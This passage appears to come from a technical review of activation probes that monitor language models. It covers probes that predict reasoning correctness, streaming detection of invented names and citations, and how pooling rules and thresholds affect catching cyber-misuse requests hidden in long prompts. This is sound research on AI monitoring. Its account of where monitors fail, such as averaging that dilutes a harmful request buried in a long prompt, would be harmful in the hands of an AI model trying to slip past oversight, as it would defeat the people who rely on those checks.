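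Another way to control for difficulty is to choose a label unrelated to it. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a forum post, describes a test with Gemma 3 27B on 500 two-option questions. The probe predicted whether option A or B was correct, and each was correct for half of the questions, so knowing that a question was hard would not help. The reasoning traces averaged 260 tokens. The probe's accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and matched the model's own accuracy only in the last 10. With only 500 questions, the test may have missed a weak early signal. The probe may also have detected which answer the model was about to give rather than the model's confidence in that answer.

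### What a correctness probe misses in long traces

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Before evaluating their probes, they decided to count a probe as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best alternative by 0.05. They trained a correctness probe on long maths traces from Qwen3 4B and 8B. By the end of a trace, it scored 0.81 on both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was statistically clear but smaller than the required 0.05.

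They also divided wrong traces by how they failed. To do this, they had the model continue from many points along each trace and estimated p(t), the share of continuations from step t that reached the right answer. For each step they then took the best value still to come:

V(t) = the largest p(t′) for any step t′ from t onward

If V is at or below 0.1 from the start, the problem was too hard for the model. If V falls to 0.1 partway through, one step ruined the trace, such as a sign error that makes the later steps wrong. If V stays above 0.1 to the end, the trace narrowly failed.

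With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter model rated 81% of the ruined traces and 47% of the near misses as right. It missed errors on problems the model couldn't solve about as often as it missed ruined traces. If the probe only recognised hard questions, those errors should be the easiest for it to catch. One possible explanation is that the probe responds to how settled a trace looks when it ends, and a model can settle firmly on a wrong answer. Such errors would resemble the repeated factual errors that probes at the answer tokens also tend to miss.

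However, that pattern depends on what the probe is trained to predict. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states to predict the continuations' success rates, and it scored ruined traces lower than near misses.

None of their individual probes beat a very simple rule for finding the step that ruined a trace. The rule guesses a step at a fixed fraction of the way through:

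t = round(f·(L − 1))

where L is the number of steps. With f at 0.7 and 21 steps, it guesses step 14. In ten runs on the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step never beat the rule, where a hit was any guess within two steps. Averaging five such probes beat it under one of two training schemes, so the states do seem to contain something beyond length.

Two problems limit this result. The labels are based on 4 to 16 continuations per point, so many may be off by several steps. For about half of the traces, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. A study with correctly aligned positions might find the step more accurately.

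### Do monitors need the hidden states?

Even a signal about the attempt may not require access to the model's internals. Kirin found that a classifier using word counts from the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, about the same as the probe. A fine-tuned language model given the same tokens ranked 72% correctly.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give a stronger example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They had small Qwen3 models write conclusions from logical premises and used two larger models to judge the conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking and 0.970 under lenient marking. Hidden-state probes scored 0.818 and 0.837, and combining them with the text features did not improve the predictions. The models mostly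 failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so their errors were visible in the text, unlike a wrong but well-formed answer such as "New Haven".

The marking method also affected the results. When Villuri and colleagues marked answers by matching keywords, the probe did nearly as well as the text features. But keyword labels partly reflect wording, so any hidden state that reflects wording can predict them, even if it contains no information about correctness.

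In the main experiment, the model had to answer "YES" or "NO" to whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Each set appeared once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one, so the difficulty of the premises couldn't distinguish the two. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" all 1,200 times, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for types of argument absent from the probe's training data.

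Most of this seemingly hidden knowledge was already in the model's output scores. Villuri and colleagues calculated the margin

m = score for "YES" − score for "NO"

where the scores are the model's raw values before it turns them into probabilities. The model answers "YES" whenever m is above zero. The margin was always positive, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Say it is 4 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one. The model answers "YES" to both, but moving the threshold from 0 to 3 makes both verdicts right. A fitted threshold of about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

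| Qwen3 model | Output margin | Hidden-state probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| 4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| 8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The probe's advantage nearly disappears in the larger models. But the margin, like P(True), requires asking the model to judge a statement, while a probe can use states that the model computes anyway as it writes.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compares how well probes and output probabilities separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. It mainly studies diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and revise many positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. For DiffuCoder-7B, a probe on the average state of the finished program had a within-question AUROC of 0.842, and the certainty of the model's token predictions scored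 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe scored 0.677 and token probability 0.703.

These comparisons are small, with 19 and 56 problems, and Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they report, which favors the probe. Still, the probe picks up more than style, since it separated passing from failing programs with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69 when they differed by a small edit, such as "<=" in place of "<". So these models have information about the particular attempt, but their output probabilities contain about as much of it as the probe finds.

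### What transfer shows

One reply to both objections is that probes often transfer better than text classifiers. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, the probe reached 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a score based on word overlap with the premises and 0.642 for a general text encoder. The probe also scored 0.90 on invalid conclusions made from almost the same words as the valid ones. It still drew partly on how plausible a conclusion sounded, since a probe that never saw the premises reached 0.817.

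Whether a probe applied before the answer captures more than question difficulty varies by model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes at the last prompt token with four classifiers that used the question's words, topic or expected difficulty. On 784 factual questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. On obscure facts, it was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences are within the variation between test splits, and choosing the best of 29 layers gave the probe a slight advantage.

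For Llama 3.2 3B, however, the probe beat the question-based classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two other trivia sets. When Kazei moved the probe between datasets without retraining, it kept about 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs. One possible reason is that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would confidently get wrong. But about 83% of the probe's lead remained when Kazei excluded refusals, so the probe wasn't mainly detecting refusals.

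The trivia direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found also transferred to birth years and cities better than a classifier of the question's text did. This is good evidence that the prompt's hidden states contain more than the surface features of a question. But every attempt at a question gets the same score at the last prompt token, so the score can only measure how difficult the question is for a particular model.

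### Controls for comparing positions

The most direct control is to sample several attempts at each question and report the within-question AUROC at every position. The last prompt token then scores exactly 0.5 by construction, which gives a fixed point from which to measure what later positions add. The available results come from different models and tasks:

| Study and model | States read | Within-question AUROC | Questions with mixed outcomes |
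|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, distilled Qwen 7B | First 4 tokens | 0.50 | 22 |
| Kirin, Ouro-RLTT | Prompt and first 48 tokens | 0.74 | 43 |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Last token of the trace | About 0.65, converted | 18 |
| Miglani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder | Average over the program | 0.68 | 56 |
| Miglani and colleagues, DiffuCoder-7B | Average over the program | 0.84 | 19 |

None of these studies follows the same attempts from the first token to the token after the answer, so the table can't show which position is best. Every row also has few mixed questions, and stronger models produce even fewer because they get most questions right every time. Researchers can choose questions of intermediate difficulty, but the results may not apply to the easy questions that a strong model rarely gets wrong.

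Even with only one attempt per question, researchers can measure how much a position adds to a question-only baseline. The strictest baseline includes the hidden state at the last prompt token. Against that baseline, Kirin found that the first 48 tokens of reasoning added 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089). How the inputs are combined also matters. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 hidden-state values together with a handful of simple features, which left the simple features with almost no influence on the result.

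Comparisons between positions should use the same attempts. When Bulut tried different cutoffs in the pre-registered test, 34 attempts were long enough to include at 128 tokens but only 13 at 2,048, so a change in the score between those cutoffs could come from the change in attempts. Measuring positions from an event, such as the first statement of an answer, also helps because the answer can come at very different token counts in different replies.

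Researchers also need to check that a supposedly early position comes before the answer. In one of Kirin's sets, 56% of the replies with a readable answer stated the correct conclusion before their final-answer line. A probe placed just before that line may be evaluating an answer already given rather than predicting one. At each position, researchers should also compare the probe with baselines that have the same information, such as a classifier that reads the text up to that token and the model's output probabilities at that point.

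## How can a monitor flag a made-up detail while the text is being written?

The tests so far mostly used replies with one answer, such as "Hartford" or the result of a sum. A request for a scientist's life story or the background to a court case produces paragraphs with dozens of names, dates and figures, most of them true and some invented. One label for the whole response is of little use, and a probe has no single exact answer token to read. A warning about an invented citation also helps little if it comes after the reader has copied the citation into a legal brief.

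A streaming monitor can flag a made-up detail during writing because it scores each token as the model produces it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, concentrating on entities such as names, dates, places and citations. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, called a span, so a monitor can score it as soon as it appears, whereas a claim may not be complete until the sentence ends. Some other systems check long text afterwards by splitting it into separate claims and searching for evidence on each. This is too slow to do while the model writes, because one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches.

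### Labelling names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that request facts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones. The new prompts covered narrow topics, biographies, research questions that request references, and US court cases. They used landmark cases because less famous ones led to too many refusals. Each prompt ended with a request for as many specific details as possible, which probably produced more invented details than ordinary questions would.

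Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then picked out the entities in each response and labelled them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. A real entity in the wrong context, such as a judge named in the wrong case, counted as an error. Obeso and colleagues treated both unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinated, the usual word for content that a model makes up.

To check the labels, they had a person look up 50 entities without seeing Claude's labels. The person's labels matched Claude's 84% of the time, though with so few entities the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. They also planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of these (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in unchanged text. It missed the other 175 errors because it hadn't picked them out as entities to label.

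The false flags matter because most details are true. If 200 of 1,000 details were false, these rates would produce 161 correct flags and 126 wrong ones, so 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would be mistaken. True facts that are hard to find online are especially likely to be mislabeled this way. A probe trained on such labels could partly learn to detect obscure details rather than false ones.

### Letting one token carry the error

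The monitor is a linear probe about 95% of the way through the model's layers, and it gives each token i a score p(i). The obvious way to train it is to push up the score of every token in a hallucinated span. But if the span is "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the error may lie only in the last token, "02", because the earlier tokens could just as well begin a true statement. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine a token-wise term with a span-maximum term:

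loss = (1 − ω)·Σ a(i)·BCE(y(i), p(i)) + ω·Σ BCE(y(s), max p(i) in s)

The first sum runs over all tokens i and the second over all spans s. The label y is 1 if the token or span is hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and every token outside a span gets 0. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. The weight a(i) is 10 inside spans and 1 elsewhere, which keeps tokens outside spans from dominating the first sum, since there are far more of them.

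Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of a false "born in 2002" scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. Before weighting, the token-wise term adds up to 8.4, almost all of it from the three low-scoring tokens. The span-maximum term is only 0.11, because a false span needs just one high score. If the date were true, the same scores would give a span-maximum term of 2.3, because every token in a true span should score low.

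During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the loss from the token-wise term to the span-maximum term. The token-wise term gives the probe a signal at every token early on, and the span-maximum term later lets it concentrate on the most informative one. By the end, however, the loss no longer includes tokens outside spans, so training doesn't keep their scores low. The main tests on long text wouldn't reveal high scores on those tokens, because they evaluate only the entities that Claude picked out. A live monitor has no such list, so it could raise an alarm at any word.

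### How many made-up details it catches

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, mostly as AUROCs. Each entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, and each maths solution's score is the highest among all the tokens in the solution. Training included neither the medical questions nor the maths.

| Method | LongFact | LongFact errors caught at 10% false alarms | Medical questions | TriviaQA | Maths |
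|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and semantic entropy measures how widely it spreads it over possible meanings. In long text, the semantic entropy method has the model write ten continuations from just before the entity and measures how much they differ in meaning. This takes far more compute than a probe and works less well. Asking the model whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination was no better on long text, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68.

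Suppose a response contains 40 true details and 10 invented ones. At the 10% false-alarm rate, the best probe would catch about seven of the invented details, miss three and wrongly flag four true ones.

The adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe, also change what the model writes. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, GPT-4.1 rated the adapted model's replies better than the original's in only 34% of comparisons. The adapted model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, also fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. A stronger penalty on changes to the model's output removed both losses and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

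The probes could score well on the trivia questions by detecting difficulty alone, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. Difficulty is a weaker explanation on long text, where true and invented details appear in the same response. The 8-billion-parameter model's probes also did about equally well on people, dates, organisations and other types of entity, so they weren't just flagging the types that are most often wrong, though they could still be detecting obscure subjects.

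Probes trained only on long text came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes when tested on trivia. When tested on long text, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower than the long-text probes, however many training examples they had. Developers therefore can't avoid the expensive labelling of long text by training on short answers.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. On LongFact responses from Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.953, but the share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%. Their results table gives identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, which suggests a mistake in one of the columns.

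### The first false token

The span-maximum loss doesn't determine which token in a false span gets the highest score. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how the signal changes along a span using RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied documents, in which annotators marked unsupported passages. The responses came from Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Entropy separated the first token of a false span from supported tokens with an AUROC near 0.8, but for later tokens the AUROC was barely above 0.5.

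The likely reason is that later tokens follow from the first. A model that is unsure whether Connecticut's capital is Hartford, New Haven or Bridgeport spreads its probability across several first tokens. Once it has written "New", it predicts "Haven" confidently, even though the answer is wrong. Token probability measures how well a token fits the preceding text, which by then includes the error.

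Part of the effect may occur because the first token of any name, right or wrong, is usually harder to predict than the rest. Snel and Oh compared first false tokens with supported tokens of every kind, including words like "of". They checked for a similar pattern in supported text, but grouped those tokens by their position in the response rather than within a name. Comparing the first tokens of false names with the first tokens of true names would be a better test.

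Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found a similar gap in hidden states. A small neural network reading the states of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, had an AUROC of 0.900 for first tokens and 0.716 for later ones. The score for later tokens is still well above chance, perhaps because their states can draw on the phrase so far. First tokens aren't easy to find despite their high AUROC, because only 2.4% of tokens begin a false span. When the network marked a token as the start of a false span, it was right 32% of the time, and it found 39% of the starts.

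These results need not conflict with "born in 2002", where the error is in the last token. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was before it wrote a token, whereas a probe reading the state afterwards can also use the token itself. The result also depends on where annotators start a span, since the first token is "born" if they mark the whole phrase and "20" if they mark only the year. Comparing Obeso and colleagues' probe scores at each position in a span would show whether they usually peak at the beginning or the end.

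### How late the warning comes

AUROC doesn't measure how late a monitor reacts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, a 2026 paper, points out that a monitor that reacts ten tokens late has already let the false claim reach the reader. The paper puts the shortest possible average delay at about 1.3 tokens for a fixed false-alarm rate, and finds that detectors are much slower than this.

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a detector that combines activations from several layers. The paper reports that the detector warns within 1.2 tokens of the start of an error on average, which avoids generating another 18.4 tokens. The 1.3-token limit depends on the data and the false-alarm rate, so this result doesn't contradict it. The detector found 68.4% of the tokens in invented entities. Of the tokens it flagged, 71.8% were in invented entities and the rest were false alarms.

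In Obeso and colleagues' data, the median span is five tokens long, and 90% of spans have at most 13. If the score peaked at the last token, the warning would typically come four tokens after the entity began. A system could hide this delay by briefly holding text back. At 50 tokens per second, a 13-token buffer would delay the text by about a quarter of a second.

False words come in runs, so a monitor that detects the start of an error can keep its warning on even when confidence is high on the later words. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, found that in RAGTruth the word after a false word is also false 90.2% of the time, while the word after a supported word is false only 0.6% of the time.

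Itkin's detector uses 33 measurements of the text and no hidden states from the model that wrote it, so it also works for closed models. Scoring each word separately gave an AUROC of 0.730. A network that read the measurements in order scored 0.802, and one that read them in both directions scored 0.840. The last gain, 0.038, is a rough estimate of what later words add, and may be an underestimate because some measurements describe the whole sentence and so give even the first network some information about later words.

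### Speed, and reading with another model

For Llama 2 7B, a linear probe takes 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model needs about seven billion. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) timed much larger probes on the same model at 1.6 to 6.7 milliseconds per answer, compared with about 4.3 seconds to generate and check an answer. These probes read the complete answer rather than scoring each token, but the gap is so large that speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Gupta and Buscaldi found that memory can be an obstacle. Their method stores states from ten places in the network, and they run it only after the response is finished.

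These probes need access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide. A monitor can instead run the text through a second model, an observer, and probe the observer's states. When Obeso and colleagues used their probes this way on text from other models, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on text from the probe's own model. Larger models made better observers, though they also had more adapter weights.

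Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave an observer model the source documents, the question and the finished response, then averaged its middle-layer states over the response. Four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters scored 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth and took 60 to 198 milliseconds per response. The same observers scored only 0.418 to 0.728 when asked directly whether the response contained anything unsupported, although Rathmayr and colleagues tried just one prompt.

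One probe was tested on responses from six models, including GPT-4. The pooled scores overstate its performance because some of those models hallucinate far more often than others. When each model's responses were evaluated separately, the largest observer model averaged 0.857, and it scored 0.811 on GPT-4's responses. The method also gives only one score per finished response, so it can't identify which detail is made up or flag it while the text is being written.

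Gupta and Buscaldi tested observers on individual tokens, measuring average precision, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, found the starts of false spans in SmolLM2's text better than a probe on SmolLM2's own states did (0.471 against 0.362, where guessing gives 0.024). SmolLM2 also slightly outperformed the larger Mistral 7B on Mistral's own text (0.242 against 0.221), but that test had only 57 false spans, and simpler classifiers did better with Mistral's own states. Still, if another model's states work about as well, any well-informed reader could probably judge much of what these probes detect from the text alone, without access to the writing model's states.

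Entity labels don't suit reasoning errors, which may involve no invented name or date. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, had four models mark the errors in maths solutions and combined their marks into a label for each token. They then trained small separate models to reproduce the labels. On wrong solutions to MATH problems, a detector with 0.6 billion parameters had an F1 score (which balances precision and recall) of 64%, compared with 55% for QwQ-32B, one of the models that supplied the labels. But the small detector also flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, while QwQ-32B flagged 0.2%. Like the observers, the small detector works on finished text.

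### What to do when the monitor fires

Highlighting the suspicious words is the response that does the least harm when a flag is wrong, because the reader only has to make a quick check. A system could also search for evidence on the flagged details alone. In the response with 50 details, it would check 11 instead of all 50, but it would not check the three invented details that the probe missed.

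Stopping the model has a much larger downside. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Whenever a token scored above 0.5, the system stopped and gave a reply such as "I don't know". For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 549 to 95 and right answers from 212 to 96. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of about half the right answers too large for practical use.

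False alarms would be an even bigger problem in long text. With a 10% false-alarm rate per detail, a response containing 40 true details would have only about a 1.5% chance of triggering no false alarms, if the alarms were independent. A system that stops at the first warning would need a far stricter threshold, and would then miss more errors.

The model could also go back and try different words. *Token-Guard* (2026) scores candidate tokens during generation, discards the low-scoring ones and repairs parts of the text. This can help if the model can produce the right detail but was about to write another. Otherwise, the replacement may be just as false.

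Waiting for the end of the sentence would help a monitor catch errors in how entities are connected. For example, a sentence may blame a real senator for the failure of a real treaty that the senator supported, and the false connection may become clear only when the sentence is complete. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, another 2026 paper, reads the last token of the first sentence as a practical substitute for the exact answer tokens. This improved AUROC over reading the last token of the whole reply and needs no answer key or second model, but it assumes that the answer comes in the first sentence.

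Waiting for the full stop of a 25-token sentence, at 50 tokens per second, means either holding the text back for half a second or letting the reader see a false sentence before the warning. A single score for the sentence doesn't identify which detail is wrong. A system could highlight suspect words immediately and wait for the full stop before doing anything disruptive, such as stopping the response. It would probably need a separate probe for the full stop, since one trained on entities may be unreliable there.

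## How should a monitor combine the scores of many tokens?

A monitor that scores every token produces hundreds of scores for one response, but it usually has to make a single decision, such as whether to show a warning. A pooling rule combines the scores into one. The choice of rule can determine whether the monitor detects an invented date, because the date may take up only five tokens in a response of a thousand.

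### Seven pooling rules

Let s(t) = w·h(t) + b be a probe's score, before the sigmoid, at token t of a response with n tokens. A higher score means that something looks wrong. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, define five of the rules in the table. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the moving average and MultiMax.

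| Rule | Pooled score | Where it assumes the signal is |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s(n) | At the end, where the model has gathered it |
| Mean | (1/n)·Σ s(t) | Spread over the whole text |
| Maximum | max s(t) | In at least one token, strongly |
| Exponential moving average | max m(t), where m(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·m(t−1) | In a short burst |
| Maximum of rolling means | max of (s(t−k+1) + … + s(t))/k | In a run of roughly k tokens |
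| Attention | Σ a(t)·(v·h(t)), where a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / Σ exp(q·h(i)) | In tokens that the probe can learn to pick out |
| MultiMax | Σ over heads j of max v(j)·h(t) | In a few tokens, possibly far apart |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens, using two learned vectors. The query vector q sets each token's weight, and the value vector v sets what the token contributes. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results. In MultiMax, each head takes its highest token score instead of a weighted average, so MultiMax with one head is the ordinary maximum. Kramár and colleagues also pass each hidden state through a small neural network before applying either rule.

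Suppose a probe scores every token in a 1,000-token response. Five consecutive tokens that form an invented date get +4, and all the others get −2. The monitor raises an alarm when the pooled score is above 0. In a second response, everything is true, but a single token gets +4, perhaps because it is part of an unusual name.

| Rule | Five tokens in a row at +4 | One stray token at +4 |
|---|---|---|
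| Last token | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | −1.97 | −1.99 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 3.81 | 1.0 |
| Best rolling mean of ten tokens | 1.0 | −1.4 |

The last token and the mean miss the invented date. The maximum and the moving average catch it but also raise an alarm for the stray token. At the settings used here, only the rolling mean gets both responses right, and a different window can change that. With the 40-token window that McKenzie and colleagues used, the rolling mean for the date peaks at −1.25 and the monitor misses it. The moving average also gets both responses right when α is 0.2, peaking at 2.03 for the date and −0.8 for the stray token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for probes that detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Smoothing over about 16 tokens worked best, and both no smoothing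 and much heavier smoothing did worse.

Smoothing helps only if the probe scores the whole run highly. The span-maximum loss that Obeso and colleagues used lets a probe put its whole score on one token, such as the end of a false "born in 2002". That spike looks the same as the stray token, so a rolling mean would remove the signal the probe learned to give. A developer therefore has to choose the pooling rule and the training loss together.

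The score from attention pooling depends on the learned weights, so the example doesn't determine it, but we can calculate how much weight the date tokens would need for the monitor to catch the date. If the five date tokens again contribute +4 each and the others −2, the five need more than a third of the total weight to bring the score above 0. In a response of 1,000 tokens, each of the five must then count about 100 times as much as an ordinary token. The factor is about 9.5 for 100 tokens and about 100,000 for a million. An attention probe that learned its weights on short texts may never have needed the larger factors.

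### False alarms and delays

Taking a maximum has a cost that grows with length, because every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each token has a false-alarm rate p, and the tokens are independent, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor flags a response whenever any token's score crosses a threshold, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token gives a 100-token response about a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, assuming the scores are independent. The chance rises to 63% for 1,000 tokens and over 99.9% for 10,000. Keeping it at 1% for 1,000 tokens requires a rate of about 0.001% per token. In practice, neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so false alarms tend to cluster and affect fewer responses than this calculation predicts. But they still become more likely as responses get longer, even if the monitor uses the maximum of a rolling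 mean or moving average, because it takes that maximum over nearly as many positions. A threshold that works on short answers may therefore be far too low for long ones.

The rules also differ in how soon they react. In the example, the maximum and the moving average with α at 0.5 rise above 0 at the first token of the date. The moving average with α at 0.2 does so at the second token, and the ten-token rolling mean at the fourth. The rules that ignore stray tokens therefore react one to three tokens later here, which is a short delay compared with the length of a sentence.

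Speed of computation is not a reason to avoid any of these rules. A moving average needs only its previous value and a rolling mean only the last k scores. Attention pooling looks more expensive, but its query vector is the same at every token, so the monitor can keep two running sums:

N(t) = N(t−1) + exp(q·h(t))·(v·h(t))

D(t) = D(t−1) + exp(q·h(t))

The pooled score after t tokens is N(t)/D(t), so the monitor never has to return to earlier tokens.

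If a monitor uses the maximum score over the whole text, one token above the alarm threshold keeps the conversation flagged, even if the model corrects itself in the next sentence. The current value of a moving average falls again when later tokens score lower. In the example, it is back below 0 two tokens after the date ends.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) wanted a monitor whose score would rise at a harmful request, fall if the model refused, and rise again if the model later started to help. Instead of choosing a fixed rule, they trained a small recurrent network, which updates a memory at every token and learns what to keep in it. With the alarm set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the network detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read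 the text. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the recurrent design, since the network also learned from more than a million labelled passages.

### When the whole text matters

McKenzie and colleagues compared the simpler rules most directly. They wanted to detect conversations in which a model's output, such as medical or financial advice, could contribute to serious harm. They trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using short examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets that included medical notes and requests to use software tools.

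The attention, mean and softmax rules did best, with small differences between them. Softmax pooling is a weighted average in which a token's own score determines its weight. The last-token rule did consistently badly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the top three only on one set of doctor-patient conversations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that stakes usually depend on the whole context, which favors rules that use every token, whereas in those conversations a few specific words may have been enough to indicate the stakes.

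The probe's failures show that averaging can hide important words. Its score dropped when a request for instructions on harassing people came after a request for a holiday itinerary. In another prompt, which mentioned a signal jammer for research purposes, the value vector responded to "jammer", but the query vector gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so the probe rated the prompt as low-stakes.

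In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the attention probe had an average AUROC of about 0.92 but detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language model they tested detected 55%. They conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

The last token sometimes works better than an average over tokens. In *Attention Probes* (2025), the research group EleutherAI compared probes on two small Gemma models. Averaging did better than the last token on one collection of classification tasks and worse on another. An attention probe with eight heads usually did about as well as the better of the two, so it is a reasonable default when a developer doesn't know which tokens carry the signal.

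Learned weighting also needs more training data than a plain average. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the mean worked best when there were few training examples. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, had thousands of examples, and learned weights helped a lot in classifying toxic prompts from the states of Llama 3.2 3B. Fixed pooling had an F1 score of 73.5%, a simple learned weighting 80.5% and a much larger attention network 84.5%. The three methods ranked in the same order on two other models. But the learned probes weight the layers as well as the tokens, so not all of the gain comes from choosing better tokens.

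### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues used probes to look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts that hid a harmful request at the start, middle or end of large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

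The table gives error rates for the main rules. Kramár and colleagues selected the "rolling attention" probe for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The last column combines all their tests, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Weighted error |
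|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

On short attacks, the rules differ by a few percentage points. On long ones, the mean misses almost all of them, as expected from the worked example. Ordinary attention does little better. In Kramár and colleagues' results, it misses 88% of long attacks and raises no false alarms, although they write at one point that its weighting causes too many alarms on long prompts.

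The moving average and MultiMax find nearly all the long attacks but raise many false alarms. The researchers had set each threshold using only short prompts, so on long prompts a rule that takes a maximum had far more chances to exceed it. Adding heads can make this worse, since each one takes its own maximum. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82% of the harmless long prompts. Averaging within small windows seems to avoid both dilution and false alarms, because the rest of the prompt doesn't affect a window's average and a single odd token has less influence on it.

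Training on long prompts also solved the problem for ordinary attention, but it was 22 times as expensive, mainly because the hidden states of so many tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The choice of rule mattered far more than the starting point, but the best few rules performed too similarly to say which was best.

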